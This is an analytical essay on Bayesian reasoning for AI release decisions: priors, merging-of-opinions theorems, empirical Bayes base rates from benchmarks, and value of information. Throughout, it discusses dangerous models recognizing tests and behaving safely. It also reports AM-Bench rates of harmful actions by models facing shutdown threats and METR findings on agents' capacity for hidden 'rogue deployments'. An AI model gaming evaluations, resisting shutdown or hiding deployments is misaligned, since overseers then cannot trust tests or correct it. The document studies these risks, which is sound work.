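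People may still disagree about the cost ratio even though only a small share of the conflicts are about values. The ratio also depends on the cost of a false alarm, such as a delay to new medicines, which two people can judge very differently even if both think extinction is unacceptable. A podcast discussion of whether AI is dangerous gives guests little reason to compare these costs. Modest changes in risk aversion alone can also change the break-even probability a lot.

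### One person's prior is another's evidence

All these studies share a problem: the line between prior and evidence depends on when someone starts counting observations as evidence. Suppose Ana's 20% already takes into account some incidents in which the company's earlier models misbehaved. Before those incidents she would have said 3%, like Ben, but she thinks they are about eight times as likely if the new model is dangerous as if it is not. Ben knows about the incidents too and considers them uninformative. Ana and Ben therefore disagree about the evidence, even though their 20% and 3% look like different priors.

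Confusing priors with evidence can also produce a wrong answer. Ana's 20% already reflects the incidents, so a committee that took it as a prior and then multiplied the odds by eight for the same incidents would count them twice and reach 67%. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 makes the same mistake possible, because its "prior expectations" already include the record of earlier models in use. An evaluator who adopted those expectations and then added the record as evidence would count it twice in favor of safety.

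The advisers can avoid this by listing what each prior already includes and agreeing on a common starting point. That method works for incidents and test results, but not for facts that everyone has always known. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration knew that humanity has survived for a long time and that humans drove many large mammals to extinction. Neither group can say what it would have believed about AI before learning these facts, so nobody can tell how much of their disagreement comes from different priors and how much from different readings of the same history.

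Priors can also affect whether people think an event has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that when a question asks about AI resisting shutdown, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a "yes" as an alarming event, while a skeptic imagines one that meets the criteria only technically. Their best question could already cause such a dispute. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. But according to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR believed that agents from February and March 2026 couldn't have hidden a large one from an active company investigation. A worried reader may consider this close to a "yes", while a skeptic may point out that the agents couldn't reliably evade deactivation.

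The likelihood ratio can itself depend on a prior. Suppose some dangerous models recognize tests and then score just like safe models, while the rest behave as in the running example. If Ana thinks 10% of dangerous models can do this, her likelihood ratio for a score of 0.5 is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.37, or 0.43. If Ben thinks 90% can, his is 0.94. They can agree about the overall probability of danger and about how each kind of model behaves, yet disagree about how much the score should lower that probability.

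Knowing whether a disagreement is about the prior, the evidence or the costs helps in choosing what to investigate, though it doesn't affect the decision as long as each adviser counts everything once. Ana and Ben could argue about their likelihood ratios indefinitely, but they differ because they make different assumptions about how often models recognize tests, which an experiment could address.

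## Will evidence bring the priors together?

In the optimistic Bayesian view, people who start with different priors should end up agreeing if they keep observing the same evidence. Several theorems about the "merging of opinions" show that this happens under conditions that hold well for coin tosses but much less well for dangerous AI.

The oldest of these results, in Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), is that someone who keeps repeating an observation will almost certainly come to give the true hypothesis a probability near 1, and can know this in advance.

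Suppose one evaluator gives a model a 0.12% chance of being dangerous and another gives it a 20% chance. These figures are the final medians of the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Both evaluators then see several warning signs, and they agree that a dangerous model is three times as likely as a safe one to produce each sign.

| Warning signs | Skeptic | Worried evaluator | Difference in percentage points |
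|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 69% | 68 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 87% | 84 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 95% | 86 |
| 7 | 72% | 99.8% | 27 |
| 10 | 98.6% | 99.99% | 1 |

The worried evaluator passes 50% after two signs and the skeptic after seven. Each sign triples both evaluators' odds, so their odds differ by a factor of 208 in every row and the gap in log odds stays constant. Their probabilities converge only because neither can exceed 100%, and before they do, the gap in percentage points more than quadruples. After four signs, the evaluators might think the evidence is driving them apart, even though they agree on what each sign means.

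The two evaluators agree about the decision much sooner than they agree about the probability. At a cost ratio of 50, the break-even probability is just under 2%, and the skeptic's estimate passes it after three signs of danger. Both evaluators would then withhold the model, although one puts the probability of danger at 3% and the other at 87%. If they instead saw three equally strong signs of safety, the worried evaluator's estimate would fall below 2%, and both would release the model.

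### What Savage's result needs

Savage's proof uses the fact that likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. If the model is dangerous, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio has some average value I, and by the law of large numbers the logarithms from n observations add up to roughly n × I. The odds of danger therefore grow without limit if I is positive. Savage shows that I is positive unless each result is as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

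In practice, some signs will point to danger and others to safety. Suppose a test flags 75% of dangerous models and 25% of safe ones, with independent results each time it runs on the same model. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a pass has a ratio of 1/3. If the model is dangerous, evaluators gain an average of one net flag every two runs, because three in four results are flags. The skeptic would need about 14 runs to put the probability of danger above 50%, and about six to put it above the break-even probability.

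The result fails if the skeptic's prior is exactly zero, which no evidence can change. It also fails if dangerous models can recognize the test and behave well, since every ratio is then 1. The observations must also be independent once we know whether the model is dangerous. If seven warning signs are seven reports of a single incident, their combined ratio is 3 instead of 2,187, and the skeptic's probability should rise to only 0.36% instead of 72%.

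### Priors that agree about what is possible

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem that doesn't require independent or repeatable observations. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything they might ever observe. After n shared observations, each person has updated probabilities for the whole future. Write dₙ for the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event. The theorem says:

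If Q gives zero probability to every event to which P gives zero, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability 1.

The person with probabilities Q should therefore be certain that the two will come to agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* points out that the other person need not be certain of this, unless P also gives zero probability to every event that has zero probability under Q. When both conditions hold, the two people agree about what is possible, and both should expect their predictions to merge.

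Without this agreement, merging can fail completely. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and another is certain that it does so 60% of the time. Any finite series of tosses is possible under both views, so no number of tosses forces either person to abandon their view. But each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other considers certain, so dₙ stays at 1 however many tosses they see.

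Even when opinions merge, they can take a long time. In QuantEcon's example, one person initially expects heads on 11% of tosses and another expects heads on 89%, but neither rules out any bias. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart, but dₙ is still 0.23. It falls roughly as 5.85/√n, so reducing it to 0.05 would take about 13,700 tosses.

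The theorem also guarantees convergence only relative to the people's own beliefs. Both gave zero probability to the coin having a bias of exactly 65%, as does anyone who spreads belief smoothly over all biases, so the theorem doesn't apply to this coin. A different theorem explains why they converge here. In general, though, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't guarantee that two people will converge if both are wrong about what could happen.

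Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that, for hypotheses stated in a formal logical language, the probability of each true statement goes to 1 as evidence accumulates. The theorem requires that any two possible worlds eventually differ in something observable. Tests cannot meet this condition for a world in which a model is safe and one in which it behaves unsafely only after the last test, because the two worlds look the same throughout testing.

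*An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* (Schervish and Seidenfeld 1990, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 2012) aims to strengthen Savage's results. It extends merging from pairs of people to certain credal sets, such as a finite number of priors that agree about what is possible, together with all their weighted averages. The range from 0.12% to 20% in the example above is such a set, and ten warning signs narrow it to between 98.6% and 99.99%. A set that contains every prior strictly between 0 and 1 still shows belief inertia, even though any two of its members will eventually agree.

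*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2023) drops the requirement that people agree about what is possible. In the paper's setup, a gambler bets play money against two forecasters at the odds their forecasts imply, and may never go into debt. Vovk constructs a betting strategy whose winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit unless the forecasts converge. Such winnings discredit that forecaster, because nobody should be able to win without limit at correct odds.

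Vovk's bets can also be used to estimate how many resolved questions this takes. If two forecasters gave 0.12% and 20% to each of a series of events, every event would raise the geometric mean of the gambler's two stakes by about 10%, whether or not it happened. After 32 events, the gambler would have at least 20 times the original stake against one of the forecasters. Human extinction can supply at most one such event, and if it happened, nobody would be alive to settle the bet.

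### When people dispute what the evidence means

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about predictions of what people will observe. An evaluator wants to know whether a model is dangerous, which cannot be observed directly. Two people can agree about every future test result and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* how slight uncertainty about what the evidence means can make such a disagreement permanent.

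Their main example is easy to restate in terms of AI. Two evaluators run a very long series of tests on a model. The worried evaluator expects a dangerous model to fail 70% of them and a safe one 30%, while the skeptic expects 75% and 25%. Each is 99% sure that their own figures are accurate to within half a percentage point. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the tests are uninformative, in which case any failure rate is equally likely from either kind of model.

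The model fails 70% of the tests. The worried evaluator considers this result about 9,900 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so their probability that the model is dangerous rises from 20% to 99.96%. The skeptic expected a failure rate of either 75% or 25%, so they conclude that the tests are uninformative and stay at 0.12%. Both now expect the model to fail 70% of future tests, so their predictions have merged, as the theorem says. More of the same tests won't bring them closer to agreeing on whether the model is dangerous.

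Before the tests, each evaluator was almost certain that they would learn the truth and the other wouldn't. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, with priors of 1/3 and 2/3, the final probabilities differ by at least a third however small the evaluators' doubts about the tests become, as long as the failure rates they expect stay slightly different.

A result can make people doubt the instrument that produced it, even when it is close to the result they expected. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at three sites would be convincing evidence of a program, but if the inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would start to doubt their instruments. AI evaluators could react the same way to a monitor that flags almost everything a model does.

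Whether the disagreement lasts depends on how quickly each person's probability falls for failure rates further from the expected one. Small doubts produce only small disagreements if the probability falls exponentially, as in a normal distribution, but they can produce large ones if it falls more slowly, as in a power law. Nobody has seen enough confirmed dangerous systems to know which better describes their test results, so AI evaluators can't assume the exponential case.

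Shared evidence can even move two people's probabilities further apart. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that this happens exactly when the person with the lower probability has a likelihood ratio below 1 and the person with the higher probability has one above 1. Suppose a model gets a perfect score on an honesty test. The skeptic finds this reassuring and uses a ratio of 0.5. The worried evaluator thinks an honest model would have slipped up occasionally, and uses 1.5. The skeptic's probability falls from 0.12% to 0.06% and the evaluator's rises from 20% to 27%, though neither has reasoned incorrectly.

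Interpreting the evidence differently can also bring people's probabilities closer. In the adversarial collaboration, the median answers implied that deadly AI incidents would raise the skeptics' odds of catastrophe and lower the concerned group's, cutting the ratio between their odds from 208 to about 10. If both groups assigned the evidence the same likelihood ratio, the ratio between their odds would stay at 208, however strong the evidence was.

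### One catastrophe and many models

A catastrophe would settle the dispute over world-level priors, but ten years without one would give almost no evidence. If a 20% risk of catastrophe by 2100 is spread evenly over the remaining 74 years, the chance of avoiding one for the next ten years is 97%. With a 0.12% risk, it is almost 100%. Ten quiet years therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.97 for the 20% estimate against the 0.12% estimate. At the same constant yearly risk, it would take more than 360 quiet years to reach a ratio of 1/3, the strength of a single pass in the earlier test.

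Predictions with short deadlines are easier to check. Marcus Williams estimated a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Three years without extinction under these conditions would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.3, which is as informative as those 360 years.

Evaluators can learn faster from individual models, but companies keep replacing them, and Savage's result assumes that the thing being observed stays the same. Suppose the two evaluators see ten passes from one model, each with a ratio of 1/3. Both now put the probability that it is dangerous below 0.001% and release it. The company then trains a successor. Both evaluators think there is a 50% chance that it has inherited the old model's character, and if it has not, their original priors apply. Their probabilities that the new model is dangerous are 0.06% and 10%, so the skeptic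 would release it untested and the worried evaluator would withhold it. The old results could help more if they also changed the evaluators' estimates of how common dangerous models are, but that requires a base rate.

Evaluators may also have to make a release decision before they have enough evidence to agree. Suppose the test that flags 75% of dangerous models takes a week to run, and the evaluators stop as soon as they agree on what to do. If the model is dangerous, they have a 42% chance of agreeing to withhold it within three weeks and a 66% chance within five. If it is safe, the chances of agreeing to release it are the same. Merging theorems don't help with such deadlines, because they describe what happens as the number of observations goes to infinity. Vovk knows of no version for long-term forecasts that gives a guarantee after a finite number of observations.

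### Evidence that widens the range

A test can widen the range of probabilities in a committee's credal set whatever the result, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose the whole committee agrees that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Researchers then find a signal inside the model that may be related to danger, but they don't know in which direction. The signal might be high in 10% to 90% of dangerous models, and whatever that share is, it is low in the same share of safe ones.

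If the signal is high, the probability of danger could be anything from 1.2%, if high signals are typical of safe models, to 50%, if they are typical of dangerous ones. If the signal is low, the range is the same, but the assumption that gave 1.2% now gives 50%, and vice versa. Whichever signal the committee sees, its single agreed figure will become a wide range.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth getting before a final decision. At a cost ratio of 50 and a probability of 10%, the committee would have unanimously withheld the model. Once it sees the signal, some of its credible probabilities favor release, so the free test has made the decision disputed.

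Anyone with a definite view about how the signal relates to danger would still want to check it. If it is high in 90% of dangerous models, releasing only models with a low signal cuts the expected loss from 0.90 to 0.59. But if it is high in only 10% of them, the same policy raises the expected loss to 5.31. The committee could reasonably decide in advance to ignore the signal, but it would do better to find out whether dangerous models tend to have a high or low signal, for example by measuring it in models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

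Replacing the credal set with its midpoint would only hide the problem here, though some philosophers think dilation shows that credal sets are a bad way to represent uncertainty, since a single prior can't dilate. The midpoint would leave the probability at 10%, as if the signal were uninformative, when the signal is probably informative and the committee just doesn't know how to interpret it.

### How forecasters have updated so far

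The best recent evidence on whether forecasters are converging comes from a question that the LEAP panel answered twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with those from Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10.

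| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the gap between the two groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups' answers rose, and the superforecasters' rose more. The gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, even though everyone could see AI advancing.

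Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. These rises and falls partly cancelled out in the averages. Acemoglu and colleagues give a reason not to extrapolate from the narrowing gap. In their model, people who are slightly unsure how to interpret the evidence can move very close together over a long period and still end up far apart, because they agree on what the evidence broadly shows but not on the details.

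Experts and superforecasters now agree closely about capabilities. In Wave 8, both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The groups also gave similar forecasts for the length of software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Measured by how long a human expert would need, the experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

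Capability forecasts come much closer than danger forecasts to meeting the conditions of the merging theorems. New capability results arrive every few weeks, and forecasters mostly agree on how one benchmark score should change their prediction of the next. There is no comparable stream of results about danger, and eight weeks of debate in the adversarial collaboration did little to bring the two sides' forecasts together.

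## Can a base rate of danger be estimated from models already tested?

If evaluators knew what share of earlier AI systems had been dangerous, they could use that base rate as the prior for the next system. They would not have to guess how to turn a forecast about the world into a prior for one system.

Empirical Bayes is the statistical method of estimating a prior from many similar cases. Robbins set it out in 1956 in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*. He imagined a problem that keeps recurring, each time with a different unknown quantity drawn from the same unknown prior. Because the prior determines how often each result occurs, it can be estimated from the results of many cases together, though not from a single case.

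*The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) gives an example from baseball. Early in the 1970 season, 18 players had each batted 45 times, with success rates from 16% to 40%. Moving every rate most of the way toward the group average of 26.5% cut the total squared error in predicting the players' rates for the rest of the season by more than two-thirds.

### The beta-binomial model

The same method works for AI models that each misbehave on some share θ of their test runs. Suppose θ varies between models according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its height at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), where a and b set its shape. If a model misbehaves on r of n runs, the probability of that result is proportional to θ^r × (1 − θ)^(n−r). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add and the answer is another beta curve, with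 parameters a + r and b + n − r. The mean of that curve is the estimate for the model:

estimated rate = (a + r)/(a + b + n)

The prior counts for as much as a + b earlier runs, of which a were bad.

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable data from ten models, each put through 35 simulated workplace scenarios 25 times. In each scenario, the model faces a threat to its goals, such as a planned shutdown, and has an opportunity to do something harmful. The table shows how often each model took a harmful action, and how often it did so when the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity.

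| Model | Threat and opportunity present | Both removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The simplest way to fit the beta curve is to match its mean and variance to those of the ten rates in the middle column. The mean m is 24.3% and the variance v is 0.046, so

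a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1 = 3.0

and a is 24.3% of that, or 0.73. Now suppose an eleventh model does nothing harmful in ten runs on randomly chosen scenarios. Its observed rate is zero, but its estimated rate is 0.73/(3.0 + 10), or 5.6%.

The ten models carry only as much weight as three runs because their rates differ so much. If the rates had the same mean but a standard deviation of 5 percentage points instead of 21, the models would carry as much weight as about 73 runs, and the estimate for the new model would be 21%. So the data also determine how much weight the earlier models get in the estimate for the next one.

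The beta prior fitted here by matching moments is rough. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (2026) finds that this method doesn't really work for binomial data with a beta prior, and neither does maximum likelihood, the usual alternative. It also notes that no way of shrinking binomial rates beats the raw rates in every case.

*An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) recounts a more basic objection from the statistician Dennis Lindley, that people who use the method choose a prior after looking at the data and then treat it as if they had chosen it beforehand. The example partly avoids this problem because it fits the prior to ten models and applies it to an eleventh. Including the eleventh in the fit would count its results twice.

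### A rate of bad behavior is not a base rate

The 24.3% is the average share of runs in which a model misbehaved, whereas a base rate is the share of models that are dangerous. To estimate a base rate from these runs, an evaluator has to decide how often a model must misbehave to count as dangerous. Nine of the ten models misbehaved on more than 1% of runs, four on more than 20%, and two on more than 50%. The estimated base rate is therefore 90%, 40% or 20%, depending on which of these thresholds the evaluator uses.

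The rates also depend on what the test contains. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate falls from 62.1% to 0.3% without the threat and the opportunity, and nobody knows how often both occur in real work. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), a different test of harmful behavior by AI agents, the rates for ten model variants ranged from 22% to 98%. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 85% on that test but scored 33% on AM-Bench. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which reports automated audits of many companies' models, warns that absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behavior, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Such scores are better for comparing models than for estimating a prior.

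A harmful action in a test may also have little to do with dangerous goals. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in over half of its runs, but only 30% of its responses included written reasoning in which it recognized the threat, the opportunity and the wrongness of acting, and explained its choice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that partial reasoning may indicate limited ability rather than bad values. Conversely, a model with dangerous goals could behave perfectly in all 875 runs if it recognized that it was being tested.

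### No dangerous system among thirty

Suppose an evaluator could avoid these problems and determine whether each of 30 earlier systems was dangerous, and found that none was. The unknown θ is now the base rate, and each system is a single trial.

If 30 systems have been tested and none was dangerous, the observed rate is zero, which can't serve as a prior because no later evidence could change it. A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, a beta distribution with a = b = 0.5, which statisticians use when they want to assume little in advance. It gives an estimate of 0.5/31, or 1.6%. The rule of three gives an upper limit: with 95% confidence, the rate is at most 3/n, where n is the number of systems tested. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who haven't yet had a particular serious complication.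 For 30 systems the limit is 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%.

The table applies these figures to the running example, which has a cost ratio of 50. It also includes the uniform prior (a = b = 1), under which every base rate is equally likely.

| Figure used as the prior | Prior | Threshold | Cut-off score | Decision without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0% | Infinite | None | Release |
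| Jeffreys estimate | 1.6% | 1.22 | 1.10 | Release |
| Estimate from the uniform prior | 3.1% | 0.62 | 0.76 | Withhold |
| Rule-of-three limit | 10% | 0.18 | 0.14 | Withhold |

With the Jeffreys estimate, the evaluator withholds 14% of safe systems and releases 18% of dangerous ones, compared with 44% and 3% at a prior of 10%. The break-even probability of just under 2% lies between the Jeffreys and uniform estimates, so the evaluator would release an untested system under the Jeffreys prior but withhold it under the uniform prior, although both are meant to assume almost nothing. An evaluator using the Jeffreys prior would release an untested system after 25 earlier systems had been tested and none found dangerous. One using the uniform prior would need 50, and one using the rule of three would need 154.

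*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) explains why a decision like this one should use the mean rather than the upper limit. Only the mean affects the expected cost of a release, as is also true when several forecasts are averaged. The cost ratio already includes the harm of a miss, so using the upper limit would count that harm twice.

An upper limit can make people less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the mean of a prior based on expert advice and updated on the 13,000 results gave a 5.3% chance. An evaluator who assumed a high false-alarm rate for a danger test, intending to be cautious, would likewise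 take its warnings too lightly.

Winkler and colleagues also reject the Jeffreys and uniform priors for rare events, since both put half their weight on rates above 50%. They recommend a prior that reflects what people know. For AI, that prior is what people dispute, but we can now calculate how far 30 verdicts would go toward settling the dispute.

Suppose the skeptic (0.12%) and the worried evaluator (20%) from the adversarial collaboration each hold a prior that counts for as much as ten systems. After 30 clean systems, both estimates fall by a factor of four, to 0.03% and 5%, and the ratio between their odds falls only from 208 to 175. If one of the 30 had been dangerous, the estimates would be 2.5% and 7.5%, the ratio would be about 3, and both would withhold an untested system. A single confirmed danger can therefore narrow the range of priors much more than a clean record does. The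 effect would be smaller if the skeptic held their view more firmly. With a prior that counts for 1,000 systems, the skeptic would move only to 0.2%, and the ratio would be about 38.

### When the test makes mistakes

So far the verdicts have been perfect. A real test flags some safe systems and misses some dangerous ones, so the share it flags is

flagged share = hit rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

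Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

base rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate)/(hit rate − false-positive rate)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The rapid test had a hit rate of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.1%, so the corrected prevalence is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV.

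When danger is rare, false positives can far outnumber true ones. Suppose 1% of systems are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of those and 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it flags 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 50 of the 990 safe ones. The flagged share is 5.9%, almost six times the base rate. The formula recovers the 1% if the evaluator knows both error rates. An evaluator who believes the false-positive rate is 4% would get 2.2%, which is above the break-even probability, and one who believes it is 6% would get −0.2%, which is impossible. Thirty systems are too few to measure a base rate this low, because the test would flag 1.8 systems on average if 1% were dangerous and 1.5 if none were.

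The formula can't give a reliable estimate when a test flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a company's transaction agents, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate. If a danger test has a hit rate of 20% and no false positives, 30 clean results still allow a base rate of up to about 50%, because the rule of three limits the flagged share to 10%, which must then be divided by the 20% hit rate. If dangerous systems recognize the test and behave just like safe ones, the hit rate equals the false-positive rate and the formula divides by zero.

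The AM-Bench rates also need correcting, because an AI judge decided which runs were harmful. It agreed fairly well with a human expert on 105 responses but often labeled neutral phrases as malicious. If it catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro's corrected rate rises from 62.1% to 68%, and GPT-5.5's falls from 4.2% to 1.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's becomes −3%, which is impossible, so the judge must wrongly flag less than 3% of that model's harmless runs.

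An evaluator might need separate error rates for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one model's error rates for another assumes that the AI grader errs equally often on both. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found a case where this assumption failed. An earlier AI grader reported about twice as many murders as occurred in simulated scenarios, and the size of the error depended on which version of the model it was grading.

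### Is the next model like the earlier ones?

Even perfect verdicts on earlier systems help only if those systems are exchangeable with the next one. Systems are exchangeable when the evaluator knows nothing that distinguishes them, so the order of the results carries no information. Greenshtein and Ritov (2019), in *Comment*, call exchangeability a very restrictive assumption that real problems rarely meet.

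AI models are often related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered an exam question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. One possible cause is distillation, or training a model on another's outputs. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) lists it as a main source of hidden links between models.

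Shared mistakes on exams don't prove that danger is shared, but 30 systems may amount to far fewer independent cases. If they belong to six families whose members are all alike, the evaluator has only six observations. The Jeffreys estimate of the probability of danger for a system from a new family then rises from 1.6% to 0.5/7, or 7.1%, so such a system should be withheld if it is untested. If safety is inherited, a new system's membership in one of the six tested families is reassuring.

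It may not be possible to estimate a base rate of danger from models already tested. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) used the ancestry of 2,934 models to improve predictions of their benchmark scores. Specialized knowledge stayed close to the parent model's, but the ability to follow instructions changed substantially when developers merged models or trained them further. A tendency to pursue harmful goals could plausibly change as easily.

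The next system may also be unusual in a way that pooling hides. Efron calls this the Clemente problem, after Roberto Clemente, the best of the 18 baseball players. He hit 40% early on, the pooled estimate was 29%, and he went on to hit 35%. Pooling improved the predictions overall but treated an exceptional player as an ordinary one who had been lucky. That tradeoff is acceptable in baseball but much worse for AI, because the exceptional system matters most and a method that minimizes total error across all models will tend to treat its warning signs as noise.

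More capable models may recognize tests more often, which would make them look safer than earlier models. In its *Petri 2.0* audits, Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, which led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Most of the audited models misbehaved about as often as before. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers focused mainly on cases where a model says in its reasoning that it is being tested, and they had no concrete evidence about models that notice without saying so.

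Published test results aren't a random sample. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, said it couldn't test every released model and chose models by their estimated risk of having harmful capabilities. This selection makes danger look more common than it is, while a company that withholds an alarming internal result makes it look rarer. An evaluator who doesn't know the size of each effect can't tell whether the published rate is too high or too low.

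Researchers can check whether exchangeability holds well enough once the right answers are known. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses earlier models to correct an AI rater's predictions of how people will judge a new one. It tests the method by treating each of 73 models in turn as the new one and comparing the predictions with people's actual votes. To run this check for danger, researchers would need a list of models known to be dangerous.

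### Letting the rate vary with capability

An evaluator can divide systems into groups whose members are more alike than the systems as a whole, but Greenshtein and Ritov point out that groups that are too small give poor estimates. Splitting the 30 clean systems into three capability bands of ten raises the Jeffreys estimate from 1.6% for all 30 to 4.5% for each band, even though nobody has found any danger.

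A hierarchical model is a compromise between one large group and many small ones. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, developed a set of such models at the AI Security Institute for evaluations with few data points, sometimes fewer than 20. Adapted to the base rate, a simple version would be

log odds of danger = α + β × capability + family effect

The slope β lets the rate of danger rise or fall with capability. The family effect lets related AI models resemble one another. The statistical model pulls each family's estimate toward the overall pattern, more strongly when the family has few results.

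Estimating a base rate from tested models works well when the data include both good and bad results at several levels of capability. On AM-Bench, for instance, the rate of bad results fell from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.2% for Sonnet 4.6. A hierarchical model could estimate the slope of that trend, but the slope wouldn't show whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognizing tests.

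When no tested system was dangerous, the estimate of how danger changes with capability comes almost entirely from the prior. Suppose the 30 tested systems all belong to one generation, and the next system is two generations ahead. If each generation triples the odds of danger, the Jeffreys estimate rises from 1.6% to 13%. If each generation cuts the odds to a third, it falls to 0.18%. The 30 results fit both assumptions equally well, but the thresholds they imply differ by a factor of 81. The median superforecaster's 0.38% and the median AI expert's 3% differ by a factor of only about 8, so extrapolating to a more capable system can introduce more disagreement than the base rate was supposed to remove.

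## Is it worth more to study the prior or the system?

An evaluator with a limited budget can spend it on a better estimate of the base rate, or on more tests of the system that is waiting for a decision. Value-of-information analysis compares the two by how much each would lower the expected cost of the decision. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it for engineers later in the decade. *Value of Information* (2017) gives the standard definitions:

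expected value of perfect information (EVPI) = expected cost of the best act now − expected cost if the truth were known

expected value of sample information (EVSI) = expected cost of the best act now − expected cost after seeing a study's result

The second quantity averages over all the results the study might have. If it exceeds the study's cost, the study is worth doing. No study can be worth more than the EVPI, so an evaluator can reject any study that costs more than that without working out what it might find.

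Information is worth nothing if the best act is the same whatever the evaluator learns, because the expected cost then stays the same. Suppose nobody has tested a model, the cost ratio is 50, and the right prior is either 3% or 50%. Both are above the break-even probability of just under 2%, so the evaluator should withhold the model either way and gains nothing by finding out which prior is right. If the two possible priors are instead 0.38% and 3%, they fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability. With equal weight on each, finding out which is right lowers the expected cost by 0.27, where 1 is the cost of withholding a safe system.

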